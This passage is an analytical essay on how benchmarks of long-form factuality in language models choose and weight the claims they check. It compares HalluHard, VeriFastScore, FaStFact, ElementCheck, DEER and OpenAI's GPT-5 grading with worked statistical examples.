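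Either figure can be the right one. The average over answers describes what a user can expect from a typical answer, and the share of all claims describes how often the model's statements are wrong. To get the second from the same sample, the evaluator has to weight each claim by the inverse of its chance of selection. If answer *j* has *n<sub>j</sub>* claims and the evaluator draws *m<sub>j</sub>*, of which *f<sub>j</sub>* are false, the estimate is

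$$\hat{e} = \frac{\sum_j (n_j/m_j)\, f_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Each claim drawn from the short answer stands for 2 claims, and each one from the long answer stands for 10. The expected numbers of false claims drawn are 0.5 and 2, so the weighted share of false claims is (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 2)/60, or 35%.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavy claims influence it strongly. If half of 1,500 claims had a weight of 2 and half a weight of 10, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,040 equally weighted claims. An evaluator who wants the share of all claims can avoid uneven weights by drawing a fixed proportion from each answer, such as one claim in ten, instead of a fixed number.

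HalluHard's published rates differ slightly from an average over answers. The formula divides the total number of hallucinated claims by the total checked, so an answer with two claims counts two fifths as much as one with five or more. Short lists of claims were common in some runs. At its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 4.5 produced 1,184 claims to check in its 300 legal answers, or fewer than four per answer.

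### Does a fixed sample make up for not measuring recall?

Precision alone favours short answers, but Fan and colleagues argue that this bias matters less in HalluHard because the benchmark checks a fixed number of claims from every answer.

The argument fails in a simple case. A cautious answer contains five safe claims, all true. A thorough answer to the same question contains those five and 35 harder ones, of which 10 are false. Checking every claim gives an error rate of 0% for the cautious answer and 25% for the thorough one. Checking five random claims from each gives the same rates on average, because the covariance between random selection and error is zero. The cautious answer still scores better, although it contains only five true claims and the thorough one contains 30.

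Checking a fixed number of claims per answer prevents a model from lowering its measured error rate by writing long answers to easy questions. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions with 50 claims each, 5% of them wrong, and ten hard questions with 5 claims each, 50% of them wrong. Pooling all 550 claims gives an error rate of about 9%, because most of the claims come from the easy questions. Sampling five claims from each answer gives 27.5% on average, which is a fairer measure of how the model did on the twenty questions.

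There is little sign that short answers earned good scores in HalluHard itself. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 1,267 claims for the judge to check and had a hallucination rate of 46.4%. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced 1,477 claims and had a rate of 25.7%. But a developer who trained a model on this score could still improve the score by teaching the model to say less. Alongside VeriFact, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark that lists the facts an answer should contain, and found that high precision doesn't always come with high recall.

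The evaluator can partly fix this problem without checking more claims. The extractor lists all the claims with references before the program draws five, so the evaluator can multiply the length of that list by the share of sampled claims that passed. This gives an estimate of 5 supported claims for the cautious answer and 30 for the thorough one. Padding can raise an answer's estimate, but the estimates at least distinguish the two answers.

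Sampling also can't recover a claim that the extractor missed. In HalluHard this seems to be a minor problem, at least for research questions. The extractor found 128 claims in the ten answers that the annotators read. These included all 124 claims that at least one annotator had listed, 3 valid claims that both had overlooked, and 1 that it shouldn't have extracted. The extractor may miss more claims in legal answers, where it is prompted to skip citations with an unclear link to the text.

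### VeriFastScore: extracting and verifying in one pass

Rajendhran and colleagues kept all the claims but reduced the work per claim. Their model, VeriFastScore, reverses the usual order by searching before it extracts anything:

1. A program sends each sentence of the answer to Google and collects the top ten results.
2. It joins all the snippets into one text, about 190 of them for a typical answer.
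3. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reads the answer and the snippets together and writes a list of verifiable claims, each marked as supported or unsupported.

The model learned this from VeriScore's output on thousands of answers. Prompting a general model, GPT-4o, with a few examples didn't work. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, and it found no claims in about 29% of the answers.

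For VeriFastScore, the correlation was 0.80 over individual answers and 0.94 over the average scores of twelve language models. Scoring an answer took 23 seconds on average instead of 104, which is 4.5 times faster. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speed-up, perhaps because they averaged the ratios for individual answers.

VeriFastScore and VeriScore agree less on individual claims than these correlations suggest. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore found 66% and labeled them the same way, found 18% but labeled them differently, and missed 15%. VeriFastScore is not always wrong when the two differ. From a sentence about the hazards of rainforests, VeriScore extracted the odd claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, while VeriFastScore correctly attributed the rainstorms to unpredictable weather.

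VeriFastScore inherits VeriScore's selection of verifiable claims, along with any bias in it, and narrows that selection further by missing some claims. On the test answers, VeriScore labelled 59% of claims as supported. If the 15% that VeriFastScore misses were all unsupported, precision would rise to 69%, and if they were all supported, it would fall to 52%. The actual value is surely between the two, but the published figures don't show where.

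VeriFastScore may favor claims that the search snippets mention, because it reads the evidence while extracting claims. An ordinary extractor reads only the answer, so the search results can't affect which claims it lists. If VeriFastScore does have this bias, it would leave out invented details more often than true ones, and the measured error rate would be too low. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to give the model the same answers with and without the evidence and compare the lists.

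Searching by sentence also weakens the evidence, since a sentence that begins with "she" makes a poor query. The sentence searches found only 17% of the pages that VeriScore found with its standalone claims, though for about 60% of claims the two searches had at least one page in common.

VeriFastScore's version of F1@K differs from the original only in calculating recall from all verifiable claims in the answer, where Wei and colleagues counted just the supported ones. The six claims from the Curie answer include the false date of the chemistry prize. With *K* = 10, counting that claim raises recall from 50% to 60% and the score from 62.5% to 69.8%.

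### FaStFact: searching only when in doubt

*FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), also spelled FastFact, spends less time on searches. The system extracts claims from larger chunks of text instead of single sentences, and a language model first judges each claim without searching. If the model is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web and reads whole pages, because search snippets often leave out the relevant passage. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used the system with a confidence threshold of 0.995.

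Every extracted claim still counts towards the score, but the system selects which ones to compare with evidence. It can miss false claims that the judging model confidently labels as true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the judging model confidently labels 700 as true, including 20 of the false ones. Even if searches identify the other 80 false claims, the reported error rate will be 8% instead of 10%. This bias is probably worse when the judging model and the tested model come from the same family.

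Random sampling can correct the estimate with a tenth of the searches that the system skipped. The evaluator searches for evidence on 70 of the 700 accepted claims, chosen at random, and gives each a weight of 10. On average, this sample will contain 2 false claims, which count as 20 and bring the estimate back to 10%. The standard error is about 1.3 points.

Judging claims from memory should work better as models improve. *EAVer* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro-F1 of 72.2 on FaStFact's benchmark without any searches. The EAVer model, which is much smaller and trained to search only when uncertain, reached 74.1. It also groups related claims so that one search can serve several of them. But even a very good model needs to search to check claims about events after its training.

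The benchmark that accompanies FaStFact may prove more useful than the system. It contains 400 long answers, averaging 465 words, to prompts from five sources, including FActScore's biographies and LongFact. Human annotators corrected the lists of claims, adding missing ones and clarifying ambiguous ones, and then labelled the claims. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to test an evaluator's extraction of claims as well as its verdicts.

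### ElementCheck: keeping simple sentences whole

The researchers behind *ElementCheck* avoid most of the splitting. Their method checks a sentence as it stands unless its structure is complicated:

1. A language model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them, removes subjective parts from mixed ones, and replaces pronouns with names.
2. The model lists pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects. These pairs form a graph, in which the entities are points and the connections are lines.
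3. A program searches the web for the sentence and keeps the top ten snippets.
4. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three lines apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence.
5. Otherwise the verifier judges each pair, with the full sentence in view. One refuted pair refutes the sentence. If the evidence on some pairs is inconclusive, the model turns them into new claims and searches again.

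In the Curie answer, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" connects Curie with a place and a year. The place and the year are two lines apart, so the sentence stays whole. In the longer sentence about her prizes, if the model connects Curie with each prize and each prize with its year, 1903 and 1912 are four lines apart. The verifier therefore checks each pair separately and refutes the one that joins the chemistry prize with 1912.

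Checking sentences gives a different error rate from checking claims, so the two rates can't be compared directly. In the Curie answer, one of the three sentences to check contains an error (33%), compared with one of the six listed claims (17%).

When sentences are counted instead of claims, a model can't raise its score by adding "a scientist" to a sentence about Curie's birth, because this doesn't add to the number of sentences. But a model could still add short, safe sentences, or put all its risky statements into one long sentence, which would count as only one error.

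### Coverage, accuracy and cost

To test the method, the researchers traced the human-checked claims in FaStFact's benchmark back to the sentences they came from. This produced 5,020 labelled sentences, of which 4,098 were supported, 309 refuted and 613 inconclusive. They lost about 15% of the claims because GPT-5.1 couldn't match them to a sentence.

All methods in the table use GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which has its own model. Coverage here is the share of labelled sentences that received a verdict. The last two columns are averages across the benchmark's five sources. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes.

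| Method | Checked per answer | Searches | Tokens | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 claims | 94.0 | 58,900 | 98.5% | 55.3% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 claims | 33.6 | 30,800 | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 claims | 19.6 | n/a | 84.8% | 66.9% |
| FaStFact | 17.3 claims | 4.7 | 22,800 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 sentences | 21.3 | 25,400 | 84.8% | 68.8% |

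ElementCheck and VeriScore have nearly the same coverage and accuracy, but ElementCheck needs 37% fewer searches and 18% fewer tokens. FaStFact uses the fewest resources but is less accurate. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave it ordinary search snippets instead of full web pages, so reading full pages doesn't explain the difference. Its coverage also depends heavily on the underlying model. It averaged 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with a large Qwen model across this benchmark and two scientific ones.

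*ElementCheck* summarises each method by multiplying coverage by balanced accuracy, again averaged over the three benchmarks. ElementCheck scores 52.4%, SAFE 51.6% and VeriScore 47.4%. This measure isn't a good guide, because an evaluator that guessed at random on every sentence would score 50%, which is higher than VeriScore. A fairer test compared ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact on the 2,468 sentences that all three had covered. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for ElementCheck, 74.4% for VeriScore and 65.1% for FaStFact, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. When the task also required separating refuted sentences from inconclusive ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

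Checking whole sentences therefore saves money without losing accuracy, but there is little evidence that it produces better verdicts. In the researchers' comparison on the same set of verifiable sentences, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 68.7% for DnDScore and 69.6% for VeriFact, which both rewrite claims to restore context.

Using the graph to choose the 37% of sentences that get the closer check worked only slightly better than choosing the same share at random, by length or by number of entities. In a simplified version of the method, balanced accuracy was 66.1% with the graph and 65.1% to 65.7% with the alternatives. The second search for inconclusive pairs matters far more. Without it, the verifier recognised only 16% of the unsupported sentences, compared with 52% when every sentence was eligible for a second search.

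The method also tolerates omissions because the verifier sees the full sentence. Randomly deleting half of the extracted pairs barely changed its accuracy. Adding only 10% invented pairs did much more harm, reducing balanced accuracy from 71% to 61%. Two other language models classified between 10% and 13% of the pairs extracted in ordinary use as not grounded in the sentence.

The complete method still misses 44% of the unsupported sentences and rejects 13% of the supported ones. On this benchmark, where 18% of sentences are unsupported, these errors nearly cancel out, and the measured rate of unsupported sentences would be about 21%. For a much more accurate model, with only 5% of its sentences unsupported, the errors wouldn't cancel out, and the measured rate would be about 16%.

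ElementCheck makes its own selection in the first step, when a model decides which sentences are worth checking. About 15% of the sentences that contained a human-checked claim never received a verdict, and the published results don't show whether these were less accurate than the rest. An evaluator could also sample the remaining sentences. Checking five of the 17.5 would reduce the searches per answer from 21 to about six, close to FaStFact's number, and the evaluator could calculate how much precision the sampling lost.

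## How published evaluations choose their claims

Most readers encounter a factuality score as a single percentage in a developer's announcement or an auditor's report. To interpret it, they need to know who listed the claims, which ones they left out, and how the evaluation handled claims that nobody could confirm or refute. Publishers differ greatly in how much of this they disclose.

### How OpenAI checked GPT-5

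OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models in two ways. In one test, a grading model with web access looked for major and minor errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. The other test used public prompts from FActScore and LongFact, with o3 as the grader. OpenAI published the full grading prompts for the second test only. They tell o3 to list claims under these rules:

- List only claims about the real world, and ignore statements in stories or poems.
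- Write each claim as one sentence that makes sense alone.
- Include a claim only if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to something that does.
- List a repeated claim once.

The relevance rule is loose. In an answer about an immigration attorney, facts about immigration law would probably pass it, and this is the kind of padding that Chen and colleagues saw during training. The repetition rule is also weaker than Core. In the prompt's worked example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he served as the 44th President. Both of these count, even though the claim about his presidency all but guarantees the other.

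When the tested model had no web access, o3 also had to ignore statements about what information exists online. This is reasonable, since the model couldn't have looked, but it means OpenAI's figures with and without browsing come from slightly different selection rules.

Another copy of o3 then checks the claims in batches of ten, with up to three searches per claim, and marks each one true, false or unsure. It also sees the original answer. If the evidence contradicts a claim but not the answer it came from, o3 must not count an error. This keeps errors introduced by the lister from counting against the tested model. But if the lister changed the wrong date in the Curie answer, 1912, to the correct one, 1911, the checker would find a true claim and have little reason to look further. The safeguard can therefore lower the reported error rate but not raise it.

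OpenAI doesn't state whether it includes "unsure" claims in the denominator of its error rate. Suppose 80 claims are true, 4 are false and 16 are unsure. The error rate is 4% if the unsure claims are included, 4.8% if they are excluded, and 20% if they count as errors, which is how VeriScore treats inconclusive claims.

For the test on ChatGPT prompts, people independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since *DeepFact* (2026), a study of claims from AI-written research reports, found that specialists working without help were right about only 60.8% of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after several rounds in which they audited proposed corrections.

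Even so, 25% is a lot of disagreement compared with the error rates that OpenAI reports. Out of 1,000 claims by gpt-5-thinking, the grader would mark about 45 false. For people using the same two labels to disagree with it on 250, they would have to mark false at least 205 claims that the grader accepted. That doesn't fit OpenAI's account that the grader finds more errors than people do. The sample therefore probably contained many more errors than that model's answers, or many disagreements involved an "unsure" label. OpenAI doesn't give the sample's size or source. As in the tests of SAFE, people saw only extracted claims, so we can't tell from their agreement how many claims the grader failed to extract.

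### False claims and answers with a major error

For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI also gives the number of correct claims per answer. The last two columns below use that number to estimate the total number of claims, and the share of answers that would contain an error of any size if errors were independent. Both estimates assume that every claim is either correct or false.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent |
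|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% |

The published answer rates are far below those in the last column. One reason must be that they leave out minor errors. Another may be that errors cluster, so a few bad answers contain most of them. OpenAI doesn't report the share of claims with a major error, which would help separate the two explanations.

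From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of false claims fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major error fell by 78%. The newer model made slightly fewer claims per answer, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the two drops. Either its major errors fell faster than its minor ones, or its remaining errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

Length matters much more for long reports. If a share *e* of claims is false, errors are independent and an answer has *n* claims, the share of answers with at least one error is

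$$A = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

The table uses an error rate of 2%. In the last column, claims come in blocks of four that are either all true or all false, as might happen when one misunderstanding makes a whole passage wrong.

| Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with an error, independent | Answers with an error, blocks of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 10% |
| 40 | 2% | 55% | 18% |
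| 100 | 2% | 87% | 40% |

A developer could truthfully report that 2% of a model's claims are wrong or that 87% of its answers contain an error. One advantage of the rate per answer is that padding an answer with trivial truths can't lower it, because the error is still there.

Some developers avoid having to choose claims by asking questions with short answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant topics. Each question has only one answer to grade, so claim selection can't bias the result. But these tests don't measure how often a model adds something false when it writes several pages.

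### Claims without a reference

The longest answers now come from deep research systems, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with references. Many claims in these reports have no reference of their own, and evaluators disagree about how to count them. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which studies how well such systems revise their reports, uses two measures. *Citation faithfulness* is the share of supported claims among those that cite at least one web address, and *claim groundedness* is the share of supported claims among all extracted claims.

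Suppose a report has 100 claims, 60 of them with references, and the references support 51 of those 60. Faithfulness is 85% (51 of 60) and groundedness is 51% (51 of 100). If the system deleted the references from the nine claims they don't support, faithfulness would rise to 100% and groundedness would stay at 51%, even though the report would still make the same claims.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) connects the two kinds of measure. Let *N* be the number of claims that matter, *N<sub>A</sub>* the number with evidence that an evaluator can open and assess, and *N*<sub>2</sub> the number that this evidence fully supports. Then

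$$\frac{N_2}{N} = \frac{N_A}{N} \times \frac{N_2}{N_A}$$

In the example, 51% is 60% times 85%, assuming that the evaluator can assess all 60 references. The study uses the first figure, 51% in the example, as its main measure because a system can't improve it by hiding its evidence. It reports the last figure, 85% in the example, only together with the share of claims that evaluators could assess. This seems the best practice, and it requires just one more number than most publishers give.

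Writers tend to cite a source only the first time they use it. The developers of the Thomson models noticed this in their own tests, which split a report into claims, clarify them, and check each against the sources cited in the same paragraph. A claim can therefore fail the check because its source was cited only in an earlier paragraph. *Thomson* (2026) describes their solution, *claim propagation*. If the sources neither support nor contradict a claim, a model checks whether an already verified claim entails it. If so, the claim passes.

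Propagation keeps restated claims from being unfairly penalized, but it also raises the score of a report that repeats its supported claims. Suppose a report has ten claims, of which six are supported, two are unsupported and two restate supported ones. The score is 60% without propagation and 80% with it, because propagation counts the restatements as supported. Core would remove the restatements, giving 6 of 8, or 75%.

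None of these measures shows that a claim is true. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about a benchmark it uses, DeepResearchBench. The benchmark's citation test measures whether a page supports a statement, but the page itself may be wrong or unreliable.

### DEER: checking a whole report

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is designed to check claims throughout a report, including those without references. Experts adapted difficult exam questions from 13 subjects into its 50 report-writing tasks. GPT-5.2 grades each report on a fixed rubric of 101 criteria, while GPT-5-mini extracts and verifies the claims. Evaluating a report costs about $0.50 to $1.00.

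The extractor sorts claims into six types, A to F, and the verifier checks only A, B and C. These examples come from a passage about solar panels:

| Claim | Type | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Certain solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. | A: has a reference | Its own reference |
| The increase comes from layering different semiconductors. | B: relies on a sentence in the same paragraph | The reference for the first claim |
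| Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. | C: relies on an earlier paragraph | The reference for the first claim |
| The new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. | F: no source | Nothing |

Types D and E, like F, cover content that the verifier can't check, such as statements about the report's own structure. To find references for B and C, a model identifies the earlier sentences on which a sentence depends. If *C*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of references in sentence *i* and *R*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) the set of sentences it relies on, the verifier consults

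$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

Han and colleagues argue that a wrong link does little harm, since a claim passes only if the inherited source supports it. That requirement prevents false passes, but a wrong link can still cause false failures. The claim about land could be sensible and still fail, because an article on laboratory cells may never mention land.

Engineers could test the hurricane claim, so it is verifiable in the ordinary sense, but the verifier skips it because the report cites no source for it. This is a larger gap, because a model could invent any number of such claims without failing a check. Other parts of the score seem to penalise missing sources, since models without web search scored at most 2.33 out of 10 for information integrity, while those with search scored between 5.10 and 6.97.

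DEER reports a test of its extractor against claims that experts had listed. The extractor reads 10 or 20 sentences per call. Recall is the share of the experts' claims that the extractor captured, as judged by a language model. The F1 column shows how well it separated types A–C from the rest.

| Extractor | Sentences per call | Claims per paragraph | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
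| Experts | n/a | 7.22 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 7.91 | 96.3% | 80.4 | $1.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 7.06 | 92.7% | 80.8 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 5.54 | 92.2% | 80.4 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 5.19 | 90.7% | 79.0 | $0.10 |

Han and colleagues chose the cheapest setting, which lists 28% fewer claims than the experts but covers 90.7% of the experts' claims. Each extracted claim must therefore cover about 1.3 of the experts' claims on average. If 10% of the experts' claims were unsupported, and a merged claim counted as unsupported whenever any part of it was, about 12% of the extracted claims would be unsupported.

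Selection is weaker than extraction. The model would score an F1 of 79, for example, if it found 79% of the checkable claims and 79% of the claims it passed on were checkable. In that case, only about 72% of the claims that DEER is meant to check would reach the verifier. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many claims are missing, but not to tell whether the missing claims are less accurate than the rest.

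### What a rubric can hide

Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, uses an audit called ClaimProbe to measure factual errors and omissions that rubric scores may not reflect. ClaimProbe splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It separately measures hallucination, misattribution, citation hygiene (how well the report handles its references) and recall of necessary facts. Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence and credit claims to the wrong source while their rubric scores stayed stable.

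An experiment by Wu supports this. Wu replaced only the report-writing component of three existing systems with one that drafts each section from a list of facts linked to sources. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, but overall report quality hardly changed. With that reduction, a system with 20% hallucinated claims would drop to between 4% and 8%, while its quality score would barely change.

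DEER's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no search scored 7.20 for structure and coherence and 2.11 for information integrity. With search, its information integrity score rose to 5.57, while its structure and coherence score fell slightly to 7.13.

Wu's audit may favor the winning writer and so overstate its improvement, because Wu designed both and both work with claims linked to sources. Comparing a report with retrieved evidence also can't reveal important facts that the search missed.

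*CompareDR* (2026) is much more selective. A model grades a report on a rubric and may request one narrow, search-based fact check per criterion, but only if the result could change that criterion's score. However, the model won't request a check on a false claim that it confidently rates as true, and the few claims it does send can't be used to estimate an error rate.

### People with a model answer

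In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact judged chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility instead of basing a score on extracted claims. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, and wrote a benchmark answer for each question.

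The chatbots were often accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Annotators with a benchmark answer can catch a missing qualification more easily than a claim-by-claim check can. A verifier checking the invented answer "Patients pay a fixed charge for each prescription" will probably pass it if it finds an English health service page, although prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An annotator who knows that a good answer must distinguish the four nations will notice the omission. Asking the same question every day also shows whether a correct answer was luck.

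Asking the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks would give 1,540 answers per chatbot but cover only 22 topics. If 30% of answers have a serious fault and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used for HalluHard's samples gives a standard error of 8.8 percentage points, only slightly below the 9.8 points from asking each question once. Adding questions would reduce this error far more than adding days.

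Using human judgement also shifts the selection problem to the choice of questions and the criteria for a good answer. Full Fact makes both choices, and another organisation might make them differently. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, which lets others examine those choices. Publication also lets developers tune their models to the questions, so Full Fact will probably need new ones.

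### Comparing two published rates

Even two figures from the same developer can be misleading to compare. According to the news site Aigazine, a later OpenAI system card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of its claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of its answers. For GPT-5 Thinking, the same card reports 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, but that model's original card reported 4.5% and 4.8%.

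Within the later card, the new model is better by 27% on claims and 21% on answers. Compared with the figures in the original GPT-5 card, it would look 82% better on claims but 21% worse on answers. OpenAI must have changed something about the prompts, the grader or the model's setup between the two cards. Splitting answers into finer claims could have lowered the claim error rate, but it wouldn't have raised the answer error rate.

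A model's settings can affect its score as much as the grader does. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI doesn't always explain its evaluations properly in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In HalluHard, more reasoning cut GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions by almost half, so a model's best score can be far from its typical score.

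Before comparing two rates, a reader should therefore look for the following details.

| Detail | Case |
|---|---|
| Which claims the extractor leaves out | OpenAI excludes statements about what is available online, but only for models without web access. |
| How many claims it lists and misses | The extractor used by Han and colleagues lists 5.2 claims per paragraph, and experts list 7.2. |
| Whether the rate counts claims or answers, and which errors | The 22.0% for o3 covers answers with a major error, and the 12.7% covers all false claims. |
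| How unsure and uncited claims count | With the measures in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, the same 51 supported claims can give 51% or 85%. |
| What counts as evidence | The citation test in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* can pass a false claim if the cited page repeats it. |
| How many different questions the test has | Full Fact can repeat its 22 questions daily without learning much about other topics. |
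| Which model, settings and grader produced the rate | GPT-5 Thinking has a claim error rate of 4.5% in one card and 1.1% in another. |
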